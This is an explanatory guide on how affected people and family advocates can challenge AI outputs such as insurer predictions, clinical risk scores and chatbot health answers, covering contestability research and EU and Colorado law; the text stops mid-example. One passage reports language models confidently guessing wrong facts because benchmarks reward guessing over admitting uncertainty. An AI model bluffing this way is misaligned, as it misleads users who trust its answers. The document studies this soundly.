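# Challenging automated advice: how users and family advocates can question AI outputs

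## Who receives AI outputs and who may need to question them

Hospitals, insurers, lenders, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems when making decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan or how long to pay for nursing care. People also ask AI chatbots questions, often about their own health or a relative's. An output here means anything these systems produce that someone may act on, such as a score, classification, recommendation or written answer. Some outputs are wrong. A challenge is an attempt to have an output checked and, if it is wrong, changed or set aside. Researchers use the term "contestability" to mean openness to effective challenge.

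People's ability to challenge an AI output depends a good deal on who receives it. A patient who reads a chatbot's answer on her own phone can ask again, ring a pharmacist or ignore it. But if her insurer holds a prediction about her, she may not know it exists.

### Three kinds of output

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that people make by following the software's output so closely that it in effect decides the outcome. For example, a lender makes automated decisions if its system rejects every applicant below a set score and nobody reads the file. The same is true in practice if an employee approves the scores by the hundred and never changes one, although the law has its own tests for what counts as an automated decision.

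A recommendation goes to a professional or official, who then makes a decision about someone else. For example, a doctor may read a cancer risk estimate before choosing a treatment. The doctor can examine the patient and decide not to follow the estimate, but the patient often hears only the doctor's decision.

Advice goes to the person whose interests are at stake, or to someone helping that person, and the recipient decides what to do with it. Most chatbot answers to health questions are advice in this sense, and the reader can act on them without any institution's approval.

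These categories describe how people use an output, so one piece of software can produce all of them. A fall-risk score on a nurse's screen is a recommendation. If the hospital adds a rule that puts a bed alarm on every patient above a certain score, the score leads to an automated decision. If an app shows the score to patients at home, it is advice. A recommendation can also gradually become more like an automated decision without any change to the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's outputs without enough scrutiny.

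### The parties

The affected person is the one an output is about, or whose interests depend on it. A family advocate is a relative or friend who questions or acts on an output for that person, with or without legal authority. A representative has legal authority, for instance as an appointed agent, an attorney or a guardian. A daughter who advocates for her mother is also a representative if her mother has signed a document giving her that authority or a court has granted it.

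The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it on or for people. The European Union's AI Act draws the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that one organisation can hold both roles, and that a deployer that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's responsibilities. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider has most of the duties. The deployer must use the system as the provider intended and, to the extent that it controls the input data, make sure the data suit the system's purpose. This division matters to anyone with a complaint because a hospital, for example, can correct a wrong entry in a patient's record but usually cannot repair a flaw in a model that it bought.

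The last party is the reviewer, a person with the authority to reconsider and change an output or decision. Some reviewers work for the deployer, such as a second doctor at an insurance company, while others, such as judges, are independent.

### An invented case

In this invented case, an 84-year-old woman is in a hospital's rehabilitation unit after a fracture. Her insurer's software predicts that she needs 17 days of care. An employee of the insurer confirms the date payment will stop and rarely departs from the prediction. The hospital's own tool gives her clinician a score for her risk of falling. At home, her daughter asks a chatbot whether two of her mother's medicines are safe to take together.

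| Output | Kind | Who sees it | Who acts on it | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days of care | Automated decision, in effect | The insurer's staff; the mother receives a letter with an end date | The insurer, which stops paying | The mother, and the daughter if the care or the bill falls to her |
| Fall-risk score | Recommendation | The clinician | The clinician, who sets how freely the mother may walk | The mother |
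| Answer about two medicines | Advice | The daughter | The daughter, who may relay it, raise it with the staff or let the matter drop | The mother |

Every output in the table affects the mother, but she may have seen none of them. The insurer's letter does not have to mention software. Patients in the United States have sued insurers over predictions of this sort. If the fall-risk score is too low, she may walk unaided and fall, and if it is too high, staff may keep her in a chair when she needs to practise walking. She would have trouble tracing either outcome to a number on the clinician's screen.

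Her daughter can freely question the chatbot's answer because she asked for it, but she may have no reason to doubt it. She does have strong reason to doubt the insurer's date, but her standing to object to it may depend on legal authority she does not have.

### How a scoring system produces a number

The insurer's software and the hospital's tool are both predictive scoring systems. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, set out how such systems lead to decisions. An organisation wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. It records features that tend to go with the answer, such as age and salary. A model that developers fitted to past cases turns those features into an estimated probability, which the organisation compares with a threshold. The decision is "yes" if p̂(x̃)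 > τ and "no" otherwise, where x̃ is the set of recorded features, p̂ is the fitted model and τ is the threshold. A forecast of days in care estimates a number of days instead of a probability, but it also comes from recorded features and a model of past cases.

The record x̃ may contain a mistake, and the model's output p̂ only estimates the true probability. Even with a perfect record and a perfect model, some decisions would turn out wrong, because a careful borrower can lose her job. An organisation that picks a threshold has therefore accepted that it will make wrong decisions about some people.

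*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of an individual's estimated risk, which is the probability of the event among people with the same recorded values. If the tool gives the mother a 20 per cent risk of falling, it estimates that about 20 in 100 patients with her recorded values fall. Even if that estimate is exactly right, it does not show whether she will be one of them. Her estimated risk also depends on what the tool records. If it also recorded eyesight, she would belong to a different subgroup, with a different risk.

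Barreñada and colleagues then measured how much an estimate for one patient depends on choices that the patient never sees. They took data on 1,122 women with ovarian tumours, set 100 of them aside as a test group, and used the rest to generate a large synthetic set of training patients. They trained 59,400 models on samples of that set to estimate the chance that a tumour was malignant. The models differed in statistical method, in how the researchers defined and measured tumour features, in which hospital the training data reflected, and in which patients were sampled. The models did well across the test group. Given one patient with cancer and one without, they assigned the higher risk to the patient with cancer about 92 times in 100 on average.

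The results were much worse for single patients. Even with 10,000 training patients per model, the middle 95 per cent of the estimates for one patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 for the most extreme patient. At the usual cut-off of a 10 per cent risk, an average of 11 per cent of the models led to a different decision from the majority. When the researchers varied only the sample, the average span fell from 22 points with 400 training patients to 4 points with 10,000, but larger samples barely reduced the disagreement that came from the other choices. Malignant tumours were common in these data, at 37 per cent, and the spans would be narrower for a rarer event.

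Computer scientists call this disagreement predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that it is hard to avoid because, as long as a model makes some errors, another model can make the same number of errors about different people, and overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. They do not regard it as a failure by the developer. Barreñada and colleagues likewise think a hospital can be right to use such a model, because it may improve care across all its patients, but they say it should inform clinical decisions, not dictate them. An insurer could therefore truthfully quote an excellent accuracy figure for its software without answering the mother's complaint that 17 days is wrong for her.

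### How a chatbot produces an answer

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the model as a network of simple connected units. Each time the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections so that the model does better. Training has two main stages. The model first learns which sequences of words are likely (pretraining), and developers then refine it, often to reduce false statements (post-training). The finished model replies to the user by generating a small piece of text at a time. Some chatbots also search the web or work through intermediate steps before they reply.

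Such a system can produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to both stages of training, pretraining and post-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Post-training could in principle train the model to say when it does not know. But most of the tests developers use to judge their models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a one in ten chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. In May 2025 the researchers asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only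 if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Models have improved quickly since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems pass medical licensing exams. It also concludes that current techniques can make failures such as false information and misleading advice less frequent, but not enough for many high-stakes settings. An exam score is an average over questions, and exam questions normally include the facts a candidate needs.

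A daughter who asks a chatbot about two of her mother's medicines may not mention her mother's other illnesses and medicines. Marc Succi, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, says in AARP's *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice* that a chatbot may then answer as though the patient had none. A study of 21 AI tools that Succi co-authored supports this. The tools failed 80 per cent of the time at early stages of a case, such as listing the diagnoses to consider before much information was available, and did better at reaching a diagnosis once they had all the relevant data. Suppose the mother has weak kidneys and takes four other drugs. The chatbot's answer could be correct for most people who take the two medicines but wrong for her, and nothing in its wording would alert the daughter.

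### How many people ask AI about health

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 34 per cent had ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, such as working out the cause of a symptom or making sense of lab results. KFF (2026), a health policy nonprofit, found that 29 per cent used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17 per cent in June 2024.

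In Pew's survey, use fell from 32 per cent among people aged 50 to 64 to 17 per cent among those aged 65 and over, so in a family like the invented one the daughter is more likely to have typed a question. How often people ask for someone else is less certain. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and found that one in seven of those about symptoms or conditions concerned another person. *Health Check*, a summary for Microsoft by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, mentions ageing parents' medicines among the usual subjects. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that questions for a dependant are uncommon there and come mostly from women. In Nigeria, they made up 11 per cent of women's health conversations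 and 1 per cent of men's.

Surveys of carers give a lower figure. In December 2025, NORC's *Spotlight on Health* found that 28 per cent of American adults had given unpaid care in the past year, and that only 7 per cent of those carers used AI such as ChatGPT to help them provide it. The sample included just 321 carers, and a daughter who once asked a chatbot about two pills might well not count that as using AI for caregiving.

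Many users trust themselves to notice a bad answer. KFF found that 69 per cent of people who consult AI about health at least monthly were confident they could tell true information from false, but the poll did not test whether they could.

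## What it means for an output to be challengeable

Noticing that an AI output is wrong does not change it. The mother in the invented case may know that 17 days of care will not be enough, but her insurer will still stop paying unless someone there reconsiders. Researchers who write about contestability agree that people need more than the ability to spot a mistake, but they disagree about how much more.

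### Four definitions

Some early work treated contestability as letting people challenge a machine's predictions while using it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe one such system, which Hirsch and colleagues designed in 2017 to evaluate how psychotherapists deliver therapy. The therapist being scored is also the user, so she can correct the software's errors or record her disagreement. Hirsch and colleagues thought this especially important where someone might use the scores "as a blunt assessment tool". Their definition suits a trained person with access to the screen. In the invented case, it would let the clinician contest the fall-risk score, but not the mother, who never sees it. The definition also leaves open whether anyone has to act on a recorded disagreement.

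Lyons and colleagues studied what a wider range of people meant by contestability. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight principles for AI, one of which was that a person affected by an algorithm should have "an efficient process" for challenging its use or output. Of the 116 published responses, 65 mentioned contestability or a related idea such as appeal or redress. Some of these treated contestability as valuable in itself, and others as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. Most imagined something like an appeal against a human decision. The organisation would tell the person about the decision, explain it, and inform her of her right to contest it. She could then ask for a review, and the reviewer would make a new decision, which she may be able to contest too. Many respondents also wanted compensation or some other redress, backed by law. They gave little detail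 about what the explanation should contain, and they disagreed about who should carry out the review. Most of them were academics or businesses, so their answers are weak evidence of what people harmed by such systems would want.

*From Stem to Stern* (2024) notes that legal scholars tend to think of contestability as a right, while design researchers think of it as a property of a system. The broadest definition comes from Alfrink and colleagues, on the design side, who describe a contestable system as one open to human intervention throughout its life, including during development. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) similarly calls contestability a requirement at every stage. This lets people object to a system's purpose or training data before it has produced any output about anyone. But a hospital could consult patients at length about the design of a fall-risk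 tool and still do little for a patient who later doubts her own score.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, prefer to define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision about her. Revoking a decision here includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning it. Information meets their triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, and their overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Contestability in this sense requires only the triggering standard. They keep the definition narrow because a person questioning one decision may need quite different information from someone judging whether an organisation should use the model at all.

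Huang and Grote's definition is precise, but it leaves out everything that happens after the demand. They acknowledge that success also depends on background conditions such as the law, but an output could meet their definition even if the mother had excellent evidence and nowhere to send it. They also assume that software makes the whole decision. They note that when a professional decides with the help of a recommendation, the affected person must also find out how the professional used it, but they set that harder case aside.

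### A working definition

Together, these accounts suggest six conditions. An output is challengeable if the affected person, or someone acting for her, has notice of it, grounds for objecting, a way to submit the objection, a reviewer with power to change the result, an answer with reasons, and a remedy if she is right.

Suppose the insurer meets all six. It writes to tell the mother that software predicted 17 days, and it lists the facts the software used. One is wrong, because the record says she lives on the ground floor and she actually lives up two flights of stairs. Her daughter rings the telephone number in the letter. A doctor at the insurer reads the hospital therapist's notes, extends payment by ten days and writes to explain why.

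Suppose the letter gives only the end date. The mother can still object to the date, but she doesn't know that it came from a prediction, so she has no reason to suspect that the prediction relied on a wrong entry. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, think the only duty that applies in every case is to tell the patient that a professional received and used AI advice. They do not think doctors must give every patient a full account of the AI system, since most patients will never want to contest its advice.

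If the letter mentions the software but not the facts it used, she has notice but no grounds for a challenge. She can say she disagrees, but Ploug and Holm call a bare right to do so "empty". The grounds don't have to be proof. Under Huang and Grote's triggering standard, she only has to show that something may have gone wrong, and a wrong address is enough. If an insurer refused to look until she had proved that 17 days was too short, it would be requiring her to settle the question the review is meant to answer.

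The need for a working channel is easy to overlook because organisations often have one on paper. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users who had dealt with content moderation. Some platforms offered no review. Many of the 230 users who appealed had trouble, often because the platform had not told them how to start, and some complained that they never got a response. For the mother, a channel that takes six weeks is little better than none, because the payments stop on day 17.

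The daughter needs a reviewer who can change the result. Otherwise, she may reach a sympathetic employee who can only read the prediction back to her. She also needs an answer that gives reasons. If it says only that the insurer has upheld its decision, she cannot tell whether anyone read the therapist's notes, so she does not know whether to send them again, find better evidence or take the case to an outside body.

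The remedy can fail even when the reviewer accepts the challenge. The insurer might admit the mistake after the mother has gone home or paid for the extra days herself. A corrected prediction won't help her then, and if she paid, she needs a refund. The insurer might also extend the payment but leave the wrong address in the record, where it could distort the next prediction.

An organisation can meet most of these conditions to varying degrees, and *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a scale with more than twenty criteria for measuring this. The conditions apply less well to advice. The daughter can set aside a chatbot's answer about two medicines without a reviewer. Her more likely difficulty is having no grounds to doubt it.

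### What a challenge can be about

The mother's objection concerns a wrong fact, but Ploug and Holm argue that a patient should be able to contest four aspects of an AI diagnosis. They connect each aspect to an interest of the patient and identify thirteen pieces of information the patient would need.

| What the patient may contest | Why it matters to her | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
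| The use of her data | Privacy, and harm from inaccurate data | Which types of data the system used, and where they came from |
| Bias | Discrimination | What data developers trained it on, who labelled those data, and which biases developers tested for |
| Performance | Harm from a wrong diagnosis | How well it performs, how developers tested this, the main indicators behind her diagnosis, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would prompt a reconsideration |
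| The division of work between AI and staff | Harm from badly organised care | What the AI did, what the staff did, and who is responsible |

The last row covers the situation that Huang and Grote set aside, in which a professional uses a recommendation. A patient might accept that a tool is accurate and still object that her doctor approved its diagnosis without examining her. Ploug and Holm also explain why patients need the indicators and the alternatives as well as general performance figures. A patient who knows only that a system is sometimes wrong cannot say what it should have taken into account in her case.

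They wrote the list for medicine, where decision-makers are supposed to act in the patient's interest. They suggest that requirements could reasonably be stronger where interests conflict, as in lending or the courts. An insurer deciding how long to pay for care seems closer to a lender than to a doctor in this respect.

The form of the procedure matters too. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) identifies four basic types of contestation procedure, which vary along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A rule fixes the steps, for instance by requiring a second doctor to reply within 72 hours, while a standard might only require a fair review. The second runs from an emphasis on procedure to the creation of substantive rights, such as a right to all medically necessary care. Either kind of review could exist with or without such a right, which gives the four types.

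The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is closer to a loose standard than a detailed rule. It gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but Lyons and colleagues note that official guidance does not specify how the organisation should carry out its review. A loose standard can adapt to new technology, but it also lets the organisation whose decision is in dispute design much of the appeal.

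Substantive rights matter because a reviewer needs a standard to judge the decision against. If the mother has only a right to a review, the insurer's doctor can listen carefully and then confirm the 17 days because the software predicted them. If she also has a right to medically necessary care, the doctor has to decide whether she needs more. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which deals with government systems, adds that a person must be able to raise factors that are relevant to the legal test but missing from the software. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that people faced two obstacles. They first had to get access to evidence, and then the law had to recognise what had happened to them as a wrong.

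### How a challenge differs from explanation, recourse and refusal

Organisations often offer people something less than a real challenge, most commonly an explanation. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She understands the decision but cannot check the score, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. Conversely, a reviewer might decide the mother's case afresh from the therapist's notes, and she could win without anyone explaining how the software works. Many of the Australian respondents considered an explanation a necessary step towards contesting a decision, but Huang and Grote ask only for "information", which might be a measure of how uncertain the model was. Their wording seems better, because the facts that reveal a mistake often lie outside the model.

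Justification concerns whether an organisation should be using a model at all. Huang and Grote place the burden of showing that a model is reliable on its developers and deployers, but the burden of finding an error on the person contesting a decision. A hospital may have excellent evidence for its fall-risk tool yet give patients no way to question a score. Under Australia's "robodebt" scheme, people could contest individual decisions, but the system that produced them was unjustified. For four years, as Lyons and colleagues recount, the government used an automated system that matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent people demands for supposed debts. Some recipients had their debts overturned at a tribunal, but the government kept using the system until a class action led it to concede that the scheme was unlawful and agree to refund the payments.

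Recourse helps a person get a better result from the next decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview, which is useful if the rejection was sound. An explanation of how different inputs would change an output is called a counterfactual explanation. Huang and Grote point out that counterfactual explanations that help with recourse are usually useless for a challenge, because recourse depends on things a person can change, while many challenges depend on things that should not have counted, such as race or age. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. Advice on how to score better next time would have offered him recourse. The discrimination lawsuit instead challenged the use of the tests, on the grounds that they were irrelevant to the work and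 screened out people with certain mental health conditions.

Correcting data does not always lead to a new decision. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank corrects the figure but never reruns her application, she still has no mortgage. Other challenges concern outputs based on accurate records. Their character Yaojun is a vegan, and a hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, plausibly because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition that tends to leave him with too much iron, so a pattern that holds for vegans in general does not hold for him.

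The right to challenge an AI output is separate from the right to refuse AI altogether. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held 15 focus groups with 87 people in 2019 and 2020. Participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI, and separately to dispute or correct its recommendations. Holm (2024) also lists refusal, a second opinion and effective contestation as different rights. A patient who agrees to an AI diagnosis may later have no way to question it, and Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, warns that "consent is not contestability". An insurer might accept appeals against its AI predictions but let nobody opt out of them. Yu adds that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative.

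A clinician's power to override a recommendation protects patients only when the clinician has a reason to use it. The clinician in the invented case can disregard the fall-risk score, but if the mother does not know the score exists, she cannot mention the dizzy spells that might have changed the clinician's mind. An outside tribunal could give her a way to challenge the insurer's decision even if no clinician had the power to override it.

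### The argument from error correction

The most practical reason for letting people challenge outputs is that some outputs are wrong. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any system that decides about many people will get some of them wrong.
2. Testing shows roughly how often a system errs, but usually not which decisions are the errors.
3. The affected person often knows a relevant fact that the system lacks.
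4. Wrong decisions do more harm than it costs to review people's objections.
5. An organisation should therefore let affected people put such facts to someone who can change the decision.

The claim about what people know is plausible. Yaojun knows his diagnosis, and one of Richardson and colleagues' participants had found procedures in their own medical record that never took place. The claim about costs is easier to dispute, and the objection that accurate systems do not need challenges is strongest here. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets ten wrong, and 500 people object, including all ten who received wrong decisions. If reviewers correct those ten errors but also mistakenly reverse 5 per cent of the 490 sound decisions, they add about 25 new errors. An insurer might still prefer that result, because paying for an unnecessary week of care usually does less harm than sending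 someone home too early. But the case for review then depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how good the reviewers are. National Australia Bank raised a related concern in its response to the Australian government, saying that human reviewers could introduce bias and inconsistency.

Another objection is that challenges shift the work of finding errors onto the people the errors harm. Robodebt's letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, and many people never contested the demand. Lyons and colleagues also cite AI Now Institute research showing that governments have used their appeals processes as an excuse to resist oversight and reform. They conclude that contestability should be the last line of defence, behind lawful design, auditing and monitoring.

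This objection is right about systems that rely on challenges alone, but it does not defeat the argument, which supports asking people only for facts they are well placed to know. It is reasonable to rely on the mother to say that she lives upstairs, but not to discover that the insurer's model underestimates recovery times for everyone over 80. Even for personal facts, an organisation can do much of the work. Huang and Grote suggest that Aisha's bank should ask applicants to confirm their records, which would catch her error more reliably than any explanation of the model.

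### The argument from agency

Huang and Grote give a reason that does not depend on how many errors a system makes. They draw on the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who defends a right to explanation by arguing that people need information to advocate for themselves.

1. People have a strong interest in directing their own lives, which includes being able to answer decisions that others make about them.
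2. When an organisation decides through an opaque system and gives no usable information, a person can only accept the result or change herself to suit the system.
3. If the decision was wrong or unfair, she should not have to do either.
4. Information that lets her demand a review gives her another option.
5. The organisation therefore owes her that information.

Critics can reply that this option mainly helps people who are good at arguing. Yaojun has to connect veganism, iron, anaemia, fatigue and thalassaemia before he can say why the prediction does not fit him. In its response to the Australian government, the Gradient Institute described contestability as an opportunity that people with less knowledge, time or money are less able to use. Yu makes the same point about medicine, where the patients who could benefit most from formally equal rights may be least able to exercise them.

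Huang and Grote largely accept this. They propose case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge who would help people work out what to ask, much as a doctor's questions lead a patient to mention a relevant symptom. Some Australian respondents suggested class actions, or letting other groups contest a decision on a person's behalf. All of this costs money, and Huang and Grote do not say how much is tolerable. They do point out that the alternatives also have drawbacks. If independent bodies certify that models are safe and individuals have no say, individuals lose their agency entirely.

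The objection therefore seems to support helping people make challenges much more strongly than it supports abolishing challenges, since people who argue badly would not gain from losing the option. Much of this help comes from families. A capable daughter can do some of a case worker's job, which is good for her mother but leaves patients without such a relative further behind. Error correction does not depend on who makes the challenge, since a wrong address is equally wrong whoever reports it. The agency argument does, because the decision affects the mother's life and her wishes should direct the challenge.

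### The argument from fair procedure

Organisations exercise power over people when they use AI to allocate benefits or opportunities. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that good performance does not by itself make people accept that power as rightful. This is the most direct reply to the claim that accurate systems need no challenge.

1. An organisation with power over people should exercise it in a way they can recognise as rightful.
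2. People judge this partly by whether they had a say, whether the decision-maker was neutral and respectful, and whether they received reasons they could understand.
3. A correct output does not provide any of these things.
4. A "credible second look", meaning an impartial review that can lead to a remedy, does.
5. An organisation should therefore offer one even if its system is very accurate.

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when they feel the process is fair. If that is right, the mother could have a legitimate complaint about how the insurer treated her even if 17 days was enough.

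Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief that power is rightful, but organisations can encourage that belief without earning it. Abiri cites a study in which the outward forms of legality, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made respondents in China see even online censorship as more legitimate. A review that never changes anything might also leave people more content. To guard against "theatrical" appeals, Abiri sets three conditions: the company must not choose which cases the reviewer hears, reviewers must have guaranteed access to the record, and there must be a visible route from their decisions to remedies and changes in policy. These conditions are sensible, but they do not follow from the fact that people like being heard. They follow more naturally from the moral claim that anyone who exercises power over a person owes her reasons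 and a genuine chance to answer them.

That claim applies to human decision-makers too, so one objection is that contestability holds machines to a higher standard than people. Doctors are biased and make mistakes, and nobody can fully reconstruct their reasoning. Ploug and Holm agree, and conclude that patients should be able to contest human diagnoses as well, though the details would differ because it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. They also argue that contestability wouldn't force hospitals to use simpler, less accurate models, because almost everything on their list concerns how a system was built, tested and used rather than its internal calculations.

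This answers the objection in principle, though some proposals ask for more than people usually get from human decision-makers. Huang and Grote concede that case workers and repeated queries to a model could exceed current standards of transparency. There are some reasons to accept a higher standard for automated systems. Lyons and colleagues observe that institutions have long guarded against human error through written rules, training and decisions by panels, but are still learning how automated systems fail. People also tend to see technology as more objective than human judgement, so they may never suspect that a decision is wrong. A flawed system can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before anyone challenges it.

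## When an output counts as a decision that can be challenged

The law obliges organisations to offer notice, reasons or review for only some AI outputs. Most rules concern decisions that an organisation makes about a person, so people usually have a right to challenge an output only if it contributes to such a decision. Lawmakers disagree about how much it must contribute. The narrowest rules apply only when software decides more or less alone, while the broadest also cover many scores that a human decision-maker reads and follows.

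### The European right to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision if software alone makes it and it has legal effects for the person, such as ending a contract, or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples of automated decisions are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

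An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. An organisation can use health data in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

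European data protection authorities say in their guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by paying someone to click "approve". They expect the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

The rule is harder to apply when one company produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a loan to someone about whom SCHUFA had supplied negative information, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. But a lender would not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated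 a score, so the applicant was unlikely to get an explanation from the lender either.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have left people like the applicant without protection. They also held that Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies, so people don't have to object for the ban to apply.

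The judgment did not settle how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score meets the test, and one that treats the score as one minor factor among ten probably does not. Many organisations fall between the two. A later judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, dealt with what an organisation must explain once the test is met.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The new wording would list the situations in which software may decide alone, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to such decisions. An automated decision could also count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. People would keep the right to contest the result, but companies could more easily justify making the first decision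 without a human.

The proposal is not yet law, and the present Article 22 applies until the national governments and the European Parliament agree. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the Parliament has its own position. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the governments' main changes to the GDPR, on matters such as research and data breaches. Article 22 is not on that list, so it is unclear whether the governments support the Commission's wording.

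### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a related right that applies even when software does not decide alone. Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes most systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, determine eligibility for public benefits, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

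Article 86 therefore covers recommendations that a human decision-maker properly considered, which Article 22 does not. But it entitles people only to an explanation. A person who discovers a mistake this way has to find another law that obliges someone to correct it.

It is debatable whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems on the Annex III list until 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right already applies.

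Article 86 probably has no practical effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, belongs to the postponed chapter. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which is already part of the Act. But a court seems unlikely to enforce a right about high-risk systems before any listed system has legally become one. Until December 2027, someone who wants an explanation has a better chance under the GDPR.

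### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first American state law on AI in important decisions in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the new version dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's impact. It kept disclosure to people affected by a decision and limited rights to correct data and obtain human review. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

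The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. To count, an output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Trivial and clerical uses do not count. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, in *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), points out that a company cannot escape the Act just by having a human review each output. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who reads an AI ranking of several hundred applications and mainly interviews the people at the top.

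A rejected applicant would struggle to prove that the ranking influenced the manager. The state attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 addressed this by presuming that an output had a material influence if the decision-maker reviewed the person's score or recommendation and made a decision consistent with it (Mondaq, *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, 2026). The company could rebut this, for example with evidence that the manager had independently analysed the applications. The presumption seems fair, since the company, not the applicant, has the records. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption to match the statute.

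An example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), helps show what the Act gives people. A landlord charges a tenant a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The software used her rental history and credit score.

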